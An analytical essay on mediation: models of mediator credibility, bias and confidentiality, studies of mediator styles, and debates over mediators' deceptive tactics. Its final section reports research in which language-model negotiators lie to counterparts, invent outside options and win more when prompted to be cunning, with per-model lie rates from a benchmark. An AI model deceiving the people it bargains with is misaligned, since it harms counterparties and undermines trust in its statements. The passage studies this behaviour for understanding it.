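Mediation doesn't make war less likely in this example, although Kydd concludes that mediation of this kind does reduce conflict. An honest mediator reports "reluctant" half the time, with a 20 percent risk of war, and "resolved" half the time, with a 5 percent risk. The average is 12.5 percent, the same as without a mediator. A still benefits slightly, because it makes larger offers when they are more likely to be needed. If the mediator's information were always right, A would offer nothing to a reluctant B and 20 square miles to a resolved one, and there would be no war. A credible mediator may therefore do little for peace without good information.

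### Bias and dishonesty

A mediator can prefer one side's outcome and still report honestly what they know. In the model, the biased mediator tells the truth and the neutral one lies. The model assumes that nobody has scruples about lying, so a neutral mediator with a strong personal commitment to honesty could still be truthful, though it would be difficult to convince the parties of that commitment.

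A mediator's bias helps only if it favours the party receiving the advice. During the Falklands crisis of 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, by contrast, Russia, which sympathised with Serbia, warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

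These cases illustrate the theory but do little to test it. Milosevic had also been through months of bombing, and Kydd cites a rival account in which Russia no longer supported him and the threat of invasion mattered little. Haig's failure shows the problem with a mediator who favours the opponent, not the problem with a neutral one.

The theory also suggests why good mediators are hard to find. The ideal mediator is close to the party receiving the warning but knows a lot about its opponent. Haig understood British intentions through long association with British officials, but that association also gave Argentina reason to distrust him.

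### Reassuring both sides

Sometimes both parties want a deal but each fears the other will break it. For example, a rebel group may be willing to disarm but suspect that the government will then attack. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, asks when a mediator can reassure both sides. An earlier version, Kydd's *The Honest Broker* (2005), sets out the model in full.

Each party either keeps the agreement or betrays it. If both keep it, each gets 1, and if both betray it, each gets 0. If only one betrays it, that party gets b and the other loses a. A trustworthy party has a b of 1 or less, so it would keep the agreement if it were sure that the other side would. But it may still betray the agreement for fear that the other side will. With b = 0.5 and a = 2, it will keep the agreement only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the other side will.

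The mediator knows something about how each party has behaved before, and tells each one privately whether to trust the other. To be honest with both, the mediator must prefer no agreement to a betrayal by either side. Kydd calls this being "exploitation averse".

Suppose a mediator values a successful agreement at 10, no agreement at 0 and a betrayal at −20. The government will keep its side of the agreement if the mediator vouches for the rebels. If the rebels are 90 percent likely to keep their side, vouching is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the mediator vouches for them. If they are only 50 percent likely to keep their side, vouching is worth −5, so the mediator warns the government. A mediator who cares only about reaching peace would count a betrayal as 0. Vouching for the less reliable rebels would then be worth 5, and this mediator would vouch for any rebels, however unreliable.

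Kydd finds that, in a single round, a credible mediator must care about the issue in dispute, prefer a moderate outcome, and not be too averse to conflict. A mediator who wants a compromise dislikes betrayal because it makes outright victory for one side more likely, whereas a return to fighting by both sides may end in another stalemate. But a mediator desperate to avoid war will risk a betrayal.

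A mediator biased towards the rebels could honestly tell them whether to trust the government, but would vouch for the rebels to the government whether or not they were trustworthy. Bias can therefore help in the first model, where a warning has to convince only one party, but does harm in the second, where mutual reassurance has to convince both.

The two models also define neutrality narrowly. Their peace-only mediator doesn't care how the parties settle the dispute. Many people would also call a mediator neutral if they wanted a fair compromise, and that kind of mediator can build trust. A similar difference in definitions explains part of Kydd's disagreement with Robert Rauchhaus, who found that neutral mediators could be credible about a side's resolve. Kydd points out that Rauchhaus's neutral mediator prefers an outcome between the two sides' positions, so the findings need not conflict.

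### A reputation for honesty

A mediator who hopes to work again has another reason to be honest. In the repeated version of the trust model, the same mediator works with new parties in each round. Parties keep hiring the mediator until someone the mediator vouched for betrays an agreement, and then nobody hires the mediator again. As with the fish wholesaler, lying leaves the mediator worse off if the gain today is smaller than the expected loss of future business.

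A simplified case shows how much bias this can overcome. Suppose half of all rebel groups keep an agreement 90 percent of the time and the other half only 50 percent of the time. The mediator knows which kind each group is. A successful agreement is worth 10 to the mediator, who weights the next job by d, as before. The table shows what the mediator gains by vouching for an unreliable group and the future work the mediator can expect to lose.

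| Mediator | d | Gain from lying | Expected loss of future work | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about peace | 0.9 | 5 | 14.0 | Yes |
| Cares only about peace | 0.5 | 5 | 2.1 | No |
| Also gains 10 if the rebels betray the government | 0.9 | 10 | 15.5 | Yes |
| Also gains 30 if the rebels betray the government | 0.9 | 20 | 18.6 | No |

So a desire for future work can make up for indifference or limited bias, but not for strong bias or impatience. Kydd suggests that at Camp David in 2000, President Clinton had little reason to think about future mediation because success would have brought an enormous reward. Countries that specialise in mediation, such as the Scandinavian countries, have more reason to protect their reputations.

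These results depend on strong assumptions about what people find out. Everyone who might hire the mediator learns when a group the mediator vouched for breaks its word, but nobody checks whether the mediator lied. A broken promise therefore ends the mediator's future work even if the mediator vouched in good faith, and vouching dishonestly brings no penalty if the group happens to keep its word. False warnings never damage the mediator's reputation, although the mediator loses a possible agreement by giving one.

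Exaggerated warnings about resolve are even harder to discover. If A gives up 18 square miles and B accepts, A doesn't learn whether 10 would have been enough. In Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues' *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, mediators who lie about resolve risk exposure, and if the risk is high enough, even a peace-only mediator tells the truth. If such a mediator would lose 30 points from a war, exaggerating gains them 5 points on average in the territorial example. If they would lose 50 points from exposure, they will be honest only if the chance of exposure is above 10 percent.

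Crescenzi and colleagues argue that a free press and international organisations make deception more likely to be exposed. Their main modern example is the discovery that American claims about Iraqi weapons were false. But the United States was making a public case against an opponent, not mediating, and journalists could visit the alleged weapons sites. They would find it much harder to check what a mediator told a general in private about another government's resolve.

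### Keeping part of the message back

The mediators in Kydd's models have their own information and decide whether to report it. The economist Roger Myerson showed that a mediator who knows only what the parties say can also help, by not passing all of it on. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) describe and test a version of this idea in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*.

Two parties are dividing 100 points. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. If they fight, 30 points are lost. Two equally strong or equally weak parties get 35 each, but a strong party gets all 70 against a weak one. Each tells the mediator in confidence whether it is strong or weak, and the mediator follows this rule, which both parties know in advance:

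- If both say they are weak, the mediator proposes 50 each.
- If one says it is strong and the other says it is weak, the mediator proposes 70 for the strong one and 30 for the weak one with probability 5/8, and otherwise 50 each.
- If both say they are strong, the mediator proposes 50 each half the time and otherwise walks away, which means that they fight.

A strong party that knew its opponent was weak would refuse 50, because it could get 70 by fighting. Under this rule, a strong party offered 50 can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. If everyone is honest, the chance that the opponent is strong is 4/7, so fighting would get the party an average of 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50. That equals the offer, so the party may as well accept.

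The rule also removes the reward for bluffing. A weak party that claims to be strong may get 70 against another weak party, but if its opponent is strong, the mediator may walk away and leave it with nothing. Its expected payoff is 43.75 whether it lies or tells the truth. If both parties are honest and accept the proposals, they avoid a fight 87.5 percent of the time, more often than they could by talking directly.

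This mediator withholds information but doesn't deceive anyone. The parties know the rule, so a strong party offered 50 knows that the mediator is keeping something back, and its estimate of 4/7 is correct. The mediator would be deceiving that party if it said the opponent was strong when the opponent had admitted to being weak, or if it announced one rule and followed another. Confidentiality can conceal deceit, since neither party sees what the other said. But the benefit comes from uncertainty that both parties have agreed to. They might refuse to confide in a mediator they expected to repeat everything.

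Myerson's mediator must be willing to walk away even when another proposal might prevent a fight. Kydd objects that a mediator in an international crisis, who wants to prevent a war, couldn't credibly promise to do this. Casella and colleagues reply that professional mediators have long-term reputations to protect. So Myerson's mediator may also need a reputation, in this case for following the rule even when doing so could lead to a fight.

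The method also depends on what the parties are hiding. In Fey and Ramsay's *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010), the parties know how likely each side is to win but not how much the other minds the costs of war. Unlike its strength, a party's private costs don't affect what its opponent can expect from a fight, so uncertainty about them gives the opponent no reason to accept less. A reluctant party also has the same motive to exaggerate its resolve to a mediator as to its opponent; in the paper's example, a successful exaggeration would gain it 40 percent of the disputed territory. Fey and Ramsay prove that, in this situation, a mediator with no independent information can't achieve anything the parties couldn't achieve by talking directly.

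### A laboratory test

Casella and colleagues tested Myerson's idea with 144 people, mostly undergraduates, in 12 sessions. Each player had a one-in-two chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a one-in-three chance in the other half. Participants played 20 rounds in which they sent messages directly to each other and 20 in which they sent them to a computer mediator, with a new random partner each time. A screen displayed the computer's rule throughout. In other rounds, participants took turns as the mediator. They had no rule to follow and could propose a 50–50 or 70–30 split, or walk away.

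| | Direct messages | Computer mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Even chance of being strong** | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 57% | 38% |
| Peaceful agreements | 57% | 55% | 50% |
| **One-in-three chance of being strong** | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 30% | 64% | 49% |
| Peaceful agreements | 49% | 46% | 40% |

Weak players were much more willing to admit their weakness to the computer than to their opponent, but peace did not become more frequent. In theory, the computer's rules could have produced peace 87.5 percent of the time in the first version and 77.8 percent in the second. The actual rates were well below that.

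One reason is that many weak players still claimed to be strong, which made the computer walk away more often. Strong players also turned down many equal splits. In the first version, even those who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of these splits.

Those rejections were reasonable. Under the computer's rule, accepting 50 is only just worthwhile if everyone is honest. In that case, a strong player offered 50 has a 43 percent chance of facing a weak opponent. If only 57 percent of weak players are honest, and strong players always are, that chance rises to about 46 percent and fighting is worth about 51 points. The strong player then gains about one point by refusing, but the two players together lose 30.

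In the second version, the computer's proposals revealed what the opponent had said, and peace still didn't increase, so the fragility of the equal split can't be the whole explanation. The games may also have been harder to understand than a real dispute, and a trained mediator could have explained why a proposal was reasonable. The human mediators did worse than the computer, but they were untrained, so their results are weak evidence about professionals.

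### Newer models

*Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca, 2023) disagrees with Kydd about bias. In its model, one party has private information and the other has to make a decision. For example, a government might have to decide what reforms to offer rebels without knowing how strong they are. The mediator hears from the rebels in confidence, then uses a rule to choose a recommendation, which may deliberately blur what they said. As with Myerson's mediator, everyone knows the rule in advance and the mediator always follows it. A mediator is biased if the rule is designed to benefit one side.

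Under most conditions, the side the mediator favours makes no difference. Mediation fails with either bias if the rebels are too likely to have a reason to misrepresent themselves. If this is less likely but the two sides' interests are far apart, only a mediator biased towards the government helps, because one biased towards the rebels would protect them by telling the government nothing.

Salamanca also criticises Kydd for assuming that the mediator already has information. On this view, Haig probably learned about Britain's resolve by talking to the British government. This is a fair objection to Kydd's use of the Falklands case, though some mediators have intelligence of their own. But Salamanca can't use a model that takes the mediator's trustworthiness for granted to show that Kydd was wrong about credibility. In both models, the more useful bias is towards the party receiving the advice.

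*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, a 2026 theory paper, supports the more general point that a mediator can help by controlling who learns what. In one of its examples, competing firms have private information about demand. They learn nothing from public announcements, because every firm would want to make the same one. A mediator can make honest reports worthwhile by making what each firm learns depend on what it reported. Like Myerson and Salamanca, the paper assumes that the mediator will follow the agreed rule, which the firms would still need a reason to believe.

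## How mediators with different styles perform

The mediators in these models can only pass on information or hold it back. Many real mediators can also propose terms, offer money or threaten penalties. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three styles of mediation: *facilitation*, in which the mediator helps the parties communicate; *formulation*, in which the mediator suggests possible agreements; and *manipulation*, in which the mediator uses sanctions or rewards to press the parties to agree.

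The word "manipulation" is misleading here, because a mediator who openly offers aid in return for a signature isn't hiding anything. So evidence that manipulative mediation works is evidence about leverage, and doesn't show that deceitful mediators succeed.

Suppose the owner of a warehouse won't sell for less than $110,000 and the only buyer won't pay more than $100,000. A facilitator might get them to discuss their plans and discover that the seller needs storage for another year and the buyer has spare room. A formulator might propose a sale that includes a year's free storage. A manipulative mediator with power over both could threaten to fine each of them $10,000 if they don't agree. The seller would then accept as little as $100,000 and the buyer would pay as much as $110,000, making a deal possible.

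Nobody has deceived anyone, unless the mediator cannot impose the fine. But a sale at $105,000 leaves each side $5,000 worse off than if the mediator had stayed away. Leverage can produce an agreement that neither party wants, and both will want to get out of it if the threat lapses before they complete the sale.

### Mediators in international crises

*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared the three styles in international crises between 1918 and 2001. Manipulation did the most to produce formal agreements and help end crises, while facilitation did the most to reduce tension in the long run. One possible reason, illustrated by the warehouse example, is that an agreement that depends on a mediator's money or threats may not outlast them.

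In an earlier article with the same title as the 2006 book, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) found that mediated crises were more likely than unmediated ones to end in compromise and agreement. They drew on the same set of historical crises as Beardsley and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent. But they also ran experiments, in which mediation shortened simulated crises and left the parties more satisfied. A manipulative style was more likely to produce good outcomes than a facilitative one. Wilkenfeld and colleagues describe the facilitative style as "more restrictive", so facilitators may have done worse partly because they weren't allowed to do much.

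Comparisons of real crises are hard to interpret because mediators adapt their style to the case. In *Peacemaking Up Close*, Lindgren (2017) had international mediators read about a conflict and say how they would handle it. Lindgren randomly varied whether the conflict was intense or mild, and also interviewed 46 mediators. Mediators said they would be more forceful when the conflict was intense, apparently because they worried about the human cost of more fighting rather than their own reputations.

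If forceful mediators get the harder cases, their overall record can make them look less effective than they are. The table shows an invented example in which forceful and gentle mediators each handle 100 crises.

| | Agreements in intense crises | Agreements in milder crises | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful mediators | 40 of 80 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56% |
| Gentle mediators | 8 of 20 (40%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 64% |

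The forceful mediators do better in both kinds of crisis but worse overall, because they handle more of the hard ones. Beardsley and colleagues found that manipulation was the best style for reaching agreements. If the manipulative mediators in their data also handled harder crises, the true advantage is probably larger. The same imbalance could exaggerate the benefits of facilitation for lasting peace, because intense conflicts may be more likely to flare up again whatever the mediator does.

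Selection could also work in the other direction. Only a government with money or troops to spare can offer large rewards or make serious threats, and it may save them for crises it expects to resolve.

### A mediator with the power to punish

*Cultural contingencies of mediation* (Salmon, Gelfand and colleagues, 2013) avoided the selection problem by assigning the mediator's style at random. The study paired 55 American students with 55 Turkish students. Each pair played two tenants in a dispute, talking by video, and had 28 minutes to settle five issues, including noise, garbage and the use of a basketball court.

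About a third of the pairs had no mediator. The others received messages from a computer program playing a building manager, although the researchers told participants that a trained mediator would help them. In the formulative version, the program only suggested deals, usually ones it estimated would benefit both tenants. In the manipulative version, it made the same kind of suggestions but could also take points from tenants who made unreasonable offers, rejected good ones or made none at all. The penalties ranged from 60 points, when the manager put a tenant on probation, to 120, when it recommended eviction.

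The researchers scored each agreement from 0 to 1,000 by comparing it with the other agreements the pair could have reached. An alternative counted as better if it would have helped at least one tenant without hurting the other, and as worse if it would have hurt at least one without helping the other. Alternatives that were neither were left out, so a score of 750 means that three-quarters of the rest were worse than the agreement reached. The average score was 758.

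Neither style made a reliable difference on average, but the manipulative mediator helped pairs who distrusted each other and hurt pairs who trusted each other. The results imply that, compared with the average of the three conditions, this mediator raised scores by about 197 points among pairs whose trust was one standard deviation below average and lowered them by about 145 points among pairs whose trust was one standard deviation above average.

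The pattern was similar for whether the tenants wanted a mediator. The results for two other signs of a difficult pair, unwillingness to make concessions and discomfort with unfamiliar cultures, were in the same direction but fell just short of statistical significance.

The program sent only 11 threats, to 8 of the 18 pairs, and punished only one pair. Its first message had warned everyone about the penalties, so the effect may have come largely from participants knowing that the mediator could punish them. Cooperative tenants may have resented the warning, which would fit earlier research on disputes that weren't very heated. The analysis included only 53 pairs, so these explanations are tentative and the effect sizes are very uncertain.

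### Pressure in courts and workplaces

Most mediators can't use force or impose penalties. They can only press people verbally, for example by telling them that their demands are unrealistic. *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed 47 studies, mostly of lawsuits, family disputes and labour negotiations, for the American Bar Association. The table summarises the most relevant results.

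| What the mediator did | Settlement | Parties' views and relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the parties | Usually higher or unchanged, sometimes lower | Unchanged or worse |
| Recommended terms or assessed the case | Usually higher or unchanged | Mixed |
| Asked the parties for their own solutions | Usually higher | Unchanged or better |
| Built trust, showed empathy | Usually higher or unchanged | Usually unchanged or better |
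| Met each side beforehand to build trust | Higher | Less conflict afterwards |
| Met each side beforehand to win support for a proposal | Unchanged or lower | Conflict afterwards unchanged or worse |

These are loose patterns. For most combinations of action and outcome, at least as many studies found no effect as found an effect. The studies also defined "pressing" differently, and few corrected for differences between cases.

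In community mediation, mediators who applied more pressure got fewer settlements. The researchers thought stubborn parties caused both the pressure and the lack of settlements, because mediators press harder when nobody will move. In labour disputes, by contrast, aggressive mediators resolved a larger share of the issues. Union and employer negotiators may be more likely to expect that kind of treatment than a divorcing couple.

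The results for lawsuits are the most useful for separating pressure from deceit. Mediators who pressed hard settled more cases than those who stayed strictly neutral, but fewer than those who gave a balanced analysis of each side's case. Pressing hard worked best when mediators had told the parties at the start that they would do it. Its success evidently didn't depend on the parties failing to notice it, as the success of covert manipulation does.

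### Hostile mediators

A mediator can also bring people together by being unpleasant to both of them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Hostile Mediators* (Zhang, Gino and Norton, 2017) found in five experiments that people were more willing to reach an agreement when the mediator was hostile. In one experiment, where participants had a real incentive to negotiate well, pairs with a hostile mediator were better able to agree than pairs with a nice one. The parties seemed to feel closer to each other because they treated the mediator as a common enemy. The effect disappeared when the mediator was hostile to only one of them.

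Francesca Gino, whose other work has raised concerns about fraud, is one of the study's authors. However, in Many Co-Authors' *The Surprising Effectiveness Of Hostile Mediators* (2023), first author Ting Zhang states that Zhang collected and analysed all the data and that no one else had access to the data files. This makes the concerns about Gino's other papers much less relevant here.

A more important limitation is that the participants had no real quarrel. Scientific American's *How Tough-Guy Mediators Can Turn "Them" into "Us"* quotes Jeanne Brett, who studies dispute resolution, as saying that people in real disputes are angry before they arrive. The experimenters did not try to produce such anger. Two strangers in a chat room may find it easy to unite against a rude mediator, but divorcing spouses might each try to turn the mediator against the other.

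Participants also disliked the hostile mediators afterwards. This would matter little to someone who mediates a single dispute, but a mediator who depends on repeat business could win a settlement through hostility and lose several future clients.

A hostile mediator may really be angry, but one who feigns fury to unite the parties is deceiving them, and they would probably be less united if they realised it. Mediation researchers reserve the word "manipulation" for sanctions and rewards, but feigned hostility is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word than they are.

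### Whether mediators routinely deceive

James Coben, a law professor and mediator, argued in 2000 that mediators often deceive the people they are helping. Coben's article, "Mediation's Dirty Little Secret", appears in EDNY ADR Department's *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), a set of readings for an ethics event sponsored by a federal court in New York. The article describes mediators who exaggerate progress early on to keep the parties talking, then warn of a stalemate when a deal is close to get the last concessions from them. Some mediators also present one side's proposal as their own idea, which keeps that side from looking weak.

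Coben takes two more serious examples from a 1997 article by John Cooley on what Cooley calls mediation "magic". In one, the mediator lets a party think the other side has heard its proposal when it hasn't. In the other, the mediator invents a demand to drop later. Suppose a dismissed worker wants $90,000. The mediator tells the company that the worker wants $90,000 and a public apology, and an hour later says the worker has dropped the demand for an apology. The company thinks it has won a concession and agrees to pay.

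This is much like the negotiator's trick of pretending to disagree about an issue and then "giving in". But a mediator can do it more convincingly, because the company has no obvious reason to suspect a neutral person of making up a demand.

Some mediators have defended deception. Robert Benjamin's 1995 article "The Constructive Uses of Deception" compares mediators to the trickster of folklore. The usual justification is that mediators are helping people reach their own decision. Coben doubts that a settlement is the parties' own decision if the mediator manipulated them into it. In the example, the company might have offered $80,000 if it had known there was no demand for an apology, but it never got to make that choice.

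Whether mediators "routinely" deceive depends on what counts as deception. Coben's list of manipulative techniques includes putting a box of tissues on the table, leaving an awkward silence and copying someone's way of speaking. If these count, almost every mediator is a manipulator. But Coben's evidence about outright lies is mostly professional experience and Cooley's examples. Coben was also shocked by how many mediators at a training event approved of encouraging people to skip lunch to keep up the pressure, a tactic that may be bad practice but doesn't require lying.

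Kydd's theory would lead us to expect the false warnings of stalemate from mediators who care only about reaching a settlement. It also predicts that people will stop believing them. Coben reports that experienced clients expect such tactics, while inexperienced ones don't. A company's lawyer who has been through fifty mediations may therefore ignore a warning that frightens a worker in their first. If so, a mediator's deceit would tend to hurt the less experienced side, even if the mediator didn't intend it.

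Mediators can also make other people more honest. In an earlier article in the EDNY ADR Department's collection, Coben describes a panel of mediators who agreed that misrepresentation is widespread in mediation but that candour gets cases settled. A mediator who hears one story in private and a different one in a joint meeting may notice a lie that the other side would have missed. Most codes of ethics wouldn't let the mediator reveal it without permission, but negotiators may lie less if they know someone is comparing their stories.

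### Rules against lying

Professional rules have become stricter about deceit, at least for lawyers. When Coben wrote, Florida's rules already prohibited court-connected mediators from misrepresenting material facts, and Minnesota's prohibited them from knowingly making any false statement of fact or law. In October 2025, the American Bar Association issued *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications*, which addresses lawyers across the country who act as mediators. According to Indisputably's *ABA Issues Formal Opinion*, the opinion says these lawyers can't deceive people about the parties' bottom lines or anything else.

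The rules are more lenient towards lawyers who negotiate for a client. Suppose a worker would accept $80,000. The worker's lawyer can usually say "My client won't take less than $90,000," because the association's model rules treat this as a conventional bluff, not a statement of material fact. A mediator who knows about the $80,000 would break the rules by telling the company the same thing, but could refuse to say what the worker would accept.

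The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* explains the difference by arguing that people have more reason to rely on a neutral mediator than on an opponent. Listeners discount what an opponent says about a bottom line but may believe a mediator, so the same false statement is likely to do more damage when it comes from the mediator.

Rules like these show what the profession expects, but not how mediators behave in private. Coben doubted that regulation could reach most manipulation, because so much of it is subtle. *Trick or Treat* (Coben and Love, 2010) suggests judging each technique by whether it helps the parties make their own decision, and whether it disadvantages one side or undermines the integrity of the mediator or the process. They consider a technique more problematic the more hidden it is. By this standard, announcing a tough approach is less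 problematic than inventing a demand, even if the tough mediator is much less pleasant to deal with.

### Well-meant lies and two kinds of trust

A mediator who lies to prevent a costly lawsuit may be trying to help both sides. People might forgive such a lie, or even trust the mediator more for it. *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) tested how people respond to lies that benefit them.

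In the first experiment, 125 people online each had a partner who could lie about the result of a coin toss. Telling the truth earned the partner $2 and the participant nothing, while lying earned the partner $1.75 and the participant $1. The partners worked for the researchers, who randomly assigned each participant a partner who lied or one who told the truth. Participants then played a trust game with the same partner, and they trusted the liars more than the honest partners.

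Gratitude doesn't fully explain this, because people who only watched the exchange also trusted the liars more. In another experiment, lies that benefited both people also increased trust. But the honest partners in the first experiment were also selfish, so Levine and Schweitzer ran a further experiment that varied honesty and selfishness separately. People entrusted more money to partners who had meant well, and whether the partner had lied made no difference.

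In the last experiment, people played a game in which they had to decide whether to rely on what someone told them or check it. Well-meant lies reduced trust in this game. People seem to distinguish between trusting someone's benevolence (believing they mean well) and trusting their integrity (believing what they say). A patient might trust a kind doctor not to exploit them but still want a second opinion if the doctor tends to soften bad news.

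Mediators need people to trust both their goodwill and their honesty. People are more likely to tell a mediator what they would really accept if they think the mediator wants to help. But they also have to believe the mediator's reports of what the other side said, which they usually can't check. A mediator known for kind lies might therefore learn what each side would accept but have trouble persuading either that the other's offer is final.

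A mediator's lies are also less clearly kind than the lies in these experiments. The coin-toss liar gave up 25 cents so the participant could gain a dollar. A mediator who invents a demand gives up nothing, may gain a reputation for settling cases, and may leave one side with a worse deal. People who discovered the lie might doubt the mediator's benevolence as well as integrity.

### Trust, truthfulness and personality

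Wissler's review suggests that trust helps mediators get settlements. Private meetings before mediation increased settlement when mediators used them to build trust, but not when they used them to push a proposal. This doesn't show that the mediators deserved the trust. A mediator who planned to mislead both sides could also listen sympathetically in these meetings, and this would count as trust-building in the studies.

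The studies in this section compare mediators by how hard they press or how much sympathy they show, not by whether they tell the truth. Even Wissler's seven categories of mediator behaviour don't include deceit. To find out whether honest mediators do better in the long run, researchers could follow mediators through many cases with the same lawyers and compare what the mediators told each side with what the other side had said. They would also need to record how many cases settled, whether the parties kept to the terms, and whether the lawyers used the same mediator again. Confidentiality would make this difficult with real disputes, but researchers could simulate disputes in a laboratory and randomly assign mediators to be truthful or to mislead.

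These studies also don't show whether successful mediators have manipulative personalities, because none reports dark-triad scores. Lindgren came closest by measuring extraversion and agreeableness. Intense conflicts made extraverted mediators more forceful and agreeable mediators more likely to pressure every party instead of only some. Forcefulness is therefore a poor sign that a mediator is callous or deceitful, since agreeable people also apply pressure.

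## Whether the human evidence carries over to AI systems

Companies already use AI systems to negotiate. Walmart began in 2022, according to Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, because its staff could not renegotiate so many supplier contracts one by one. A developer who makes such a system better at bargaining might worry about also making it better at manipulating people. The human evidence suggests a reassuring argument:

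1. Among people, manipulativeness and success in bargaining are largely separate.
2. The causes of that separation also apply to AI systems.
3. So an AI system could become a good negotiator or mediator without becoming a good manipulator.

The first premise is roughly true if "manipulativeness" means willingness to manipulate, which is what the questionnaires measure. But the conclusion is about ability, and the human evidence on ability is thin because researchers have rarely measured both bargaining skill and skill at misleading in the same adults. At most, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that a good AI negotiator need not be inclined to manipulate.

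### Why ability matters more in AI systems

A person's willingness to deceive usually changes slowly. An honest negotiator who could lie very well will probably still be honest next week. In a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, a sentence of instructions can change that willingness.

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, had six language models haggle over an object that cost the seller 40 to make and was worth 60 to the buyer. They told the models to adopt various personalities, which changed their instructions but not their abilities, and counted any price above 50 as a win for the seller. Sellers told to be cunning won 64 percent of their games, compared with 33 percent for sellers with no assigned personality and 16 percent for cooperative ones.

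Sellers told to be competitive won 65 percent, but the competitive agents may not have been honest, so this result doesn't show that toughness works just as well without deceit. In a game that Jeon and colleagues print, a competitive buyer apparently threatened to go to another seller, although there was none in its instructions. The models were also fairly old, and each game was a single encounter.

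The two skills may be more closely linked in AI systems than in people. Among people, intelligence correlates at .40 with joint value in one negotiation and about .17 with credible lying, so by itself it would produce a correlation of only .07 between the two skills. But language models probably differ in general ability much more than students do, and Jeon and colleagues found that models with better scores on general tests tended to negotiate better. If general ability varies k times as much, and each skill depends on it in the same way as before, a correlation of r becomes:

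kr/√(k²r² + 1 − r²)

With k = 5, the .40 becomes .91 and the .17 becomes .65, so the expected correlation between bargaining and lying skill rises from .07 to .59. The value of 5 is invented, but the example shows how two skills could be nearly unrelated among people and still improve together from one generation of AI models to the next.

### How PieArena tested AI negotiators

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how AI negotiators behave. It tested 13 language models, all from 2025, on exercises adapted from MBA negotiation courses. Newer models may behave differently.

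The models played three negotiation exercises against each other. In one, a recruiter and a candidate settled several terms of a job. In another, an inventor licensed an invention to a firm for an upfront payment and a bonus if regulators approved it. In the third, a homeowner and a contractor haggled over a single price. Each model received private instructions about what each possible deal was worth to it and what it would get without a deal. The two sides then exchanged messages for up to six rounds. Every model played every other model 12 times in each exercise, six times in each role.

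The main measure was each side's share of the gains. If a deal leaves one side $600 better off than its outside option and the other side $400 better off, their shares are 60 and 40 percent.

Some of these models are good negotiators by the standard of trained business students. In 68 price negotiations with students, GPT-5 took 60 percent of the gains. In 40 negotiations over a job, it took 46 percent, which was not reliably different from the students' share, even though the students had just been coached in this kind of negotiation. Zhu and colleagues also had copies of the same model negotiate a similar job offer with each other. Two copies of GPT-5 found 96 percent of the possible joint gains on average, compared with 87 percent for pairs of students and 80 percent for two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

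To count lies, the researchers had GPT-5 read each transcript along with both sides' private instructions. It counted a statement as a lie if the agent invented a fact for leverage, misrepresented its own limits or outside option, or misstated the rules of the exercise. This definition includes bluffs about one's limit, which many human negotiators forgive, but excludes paltering and omissions. The lie rate is the number of lies divided by the number of messages, and one message can contain several lies.

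Another model, GPT-5.2, rated each agent's reputation from 0 to 100, averaging scores for integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. The table shows the results for agents without extra help, ordered by their share of the gains in the two exercises with several issues.

| Model | Share of gains, several issues | Lies per message, several issues | Lies per message, price only | Reputation, several issues |
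|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59% | 0.23 | 0.36 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 67 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55% | 0.16 | 0.23 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 0.23 | 0.50 | 64 |
| Grok 4 | 52% | 0.07 | 0.21 | 62 |
| Grok 3 | 50% | 0.08 | 0.35 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.35 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 0.14 | 0.30 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 65 |
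| Grok 3 Mini | 45% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 57 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 42% | 0.14 | 0.40 | 57 |
| o4-mini | 37% | 0.06 | 0.47 | 57 |

Every model except Gemini 3 Pro lied more when negotiating only over price than when negotiating over several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because arguments about price rest on claims the other side can't check, such as costs, urgency and rival quotes. With several issues, an agent can also offer trades.

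Models did not need to lie often to get good results. Grok 4 took slightly more than half of the gains with one lie in about 15 messages. In the price negotiations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied the most but took only 42 percent of the gains, while GPT-5 took 63 percent and lied much less. In the exercises with several issues, models that lied more tended to take more of the gains, with a correlation of about .47. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.11 to .81.

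GPT-5.2 had the highest reputation score although it told about one lie every three messages. The model that rated reputations was given the transcripts but not the private instructions, so it could not recognise a well-hidden lie. Like lawyers' ratings of each other, the reputation scores measure how trustworthy a negotiator seems.

### Whether lying won a larger share

Zhu and colleagues also examined whether agents took a larger share in deals where they lied more than their opponents. They analysed 3,270 deals from the two exercises with several issues, controlling for the exercise and for which models were playing. The analysis therefore measures how a model did when it lied more than usual for that pairing, and does not test whether dishonest models are better negotiators.

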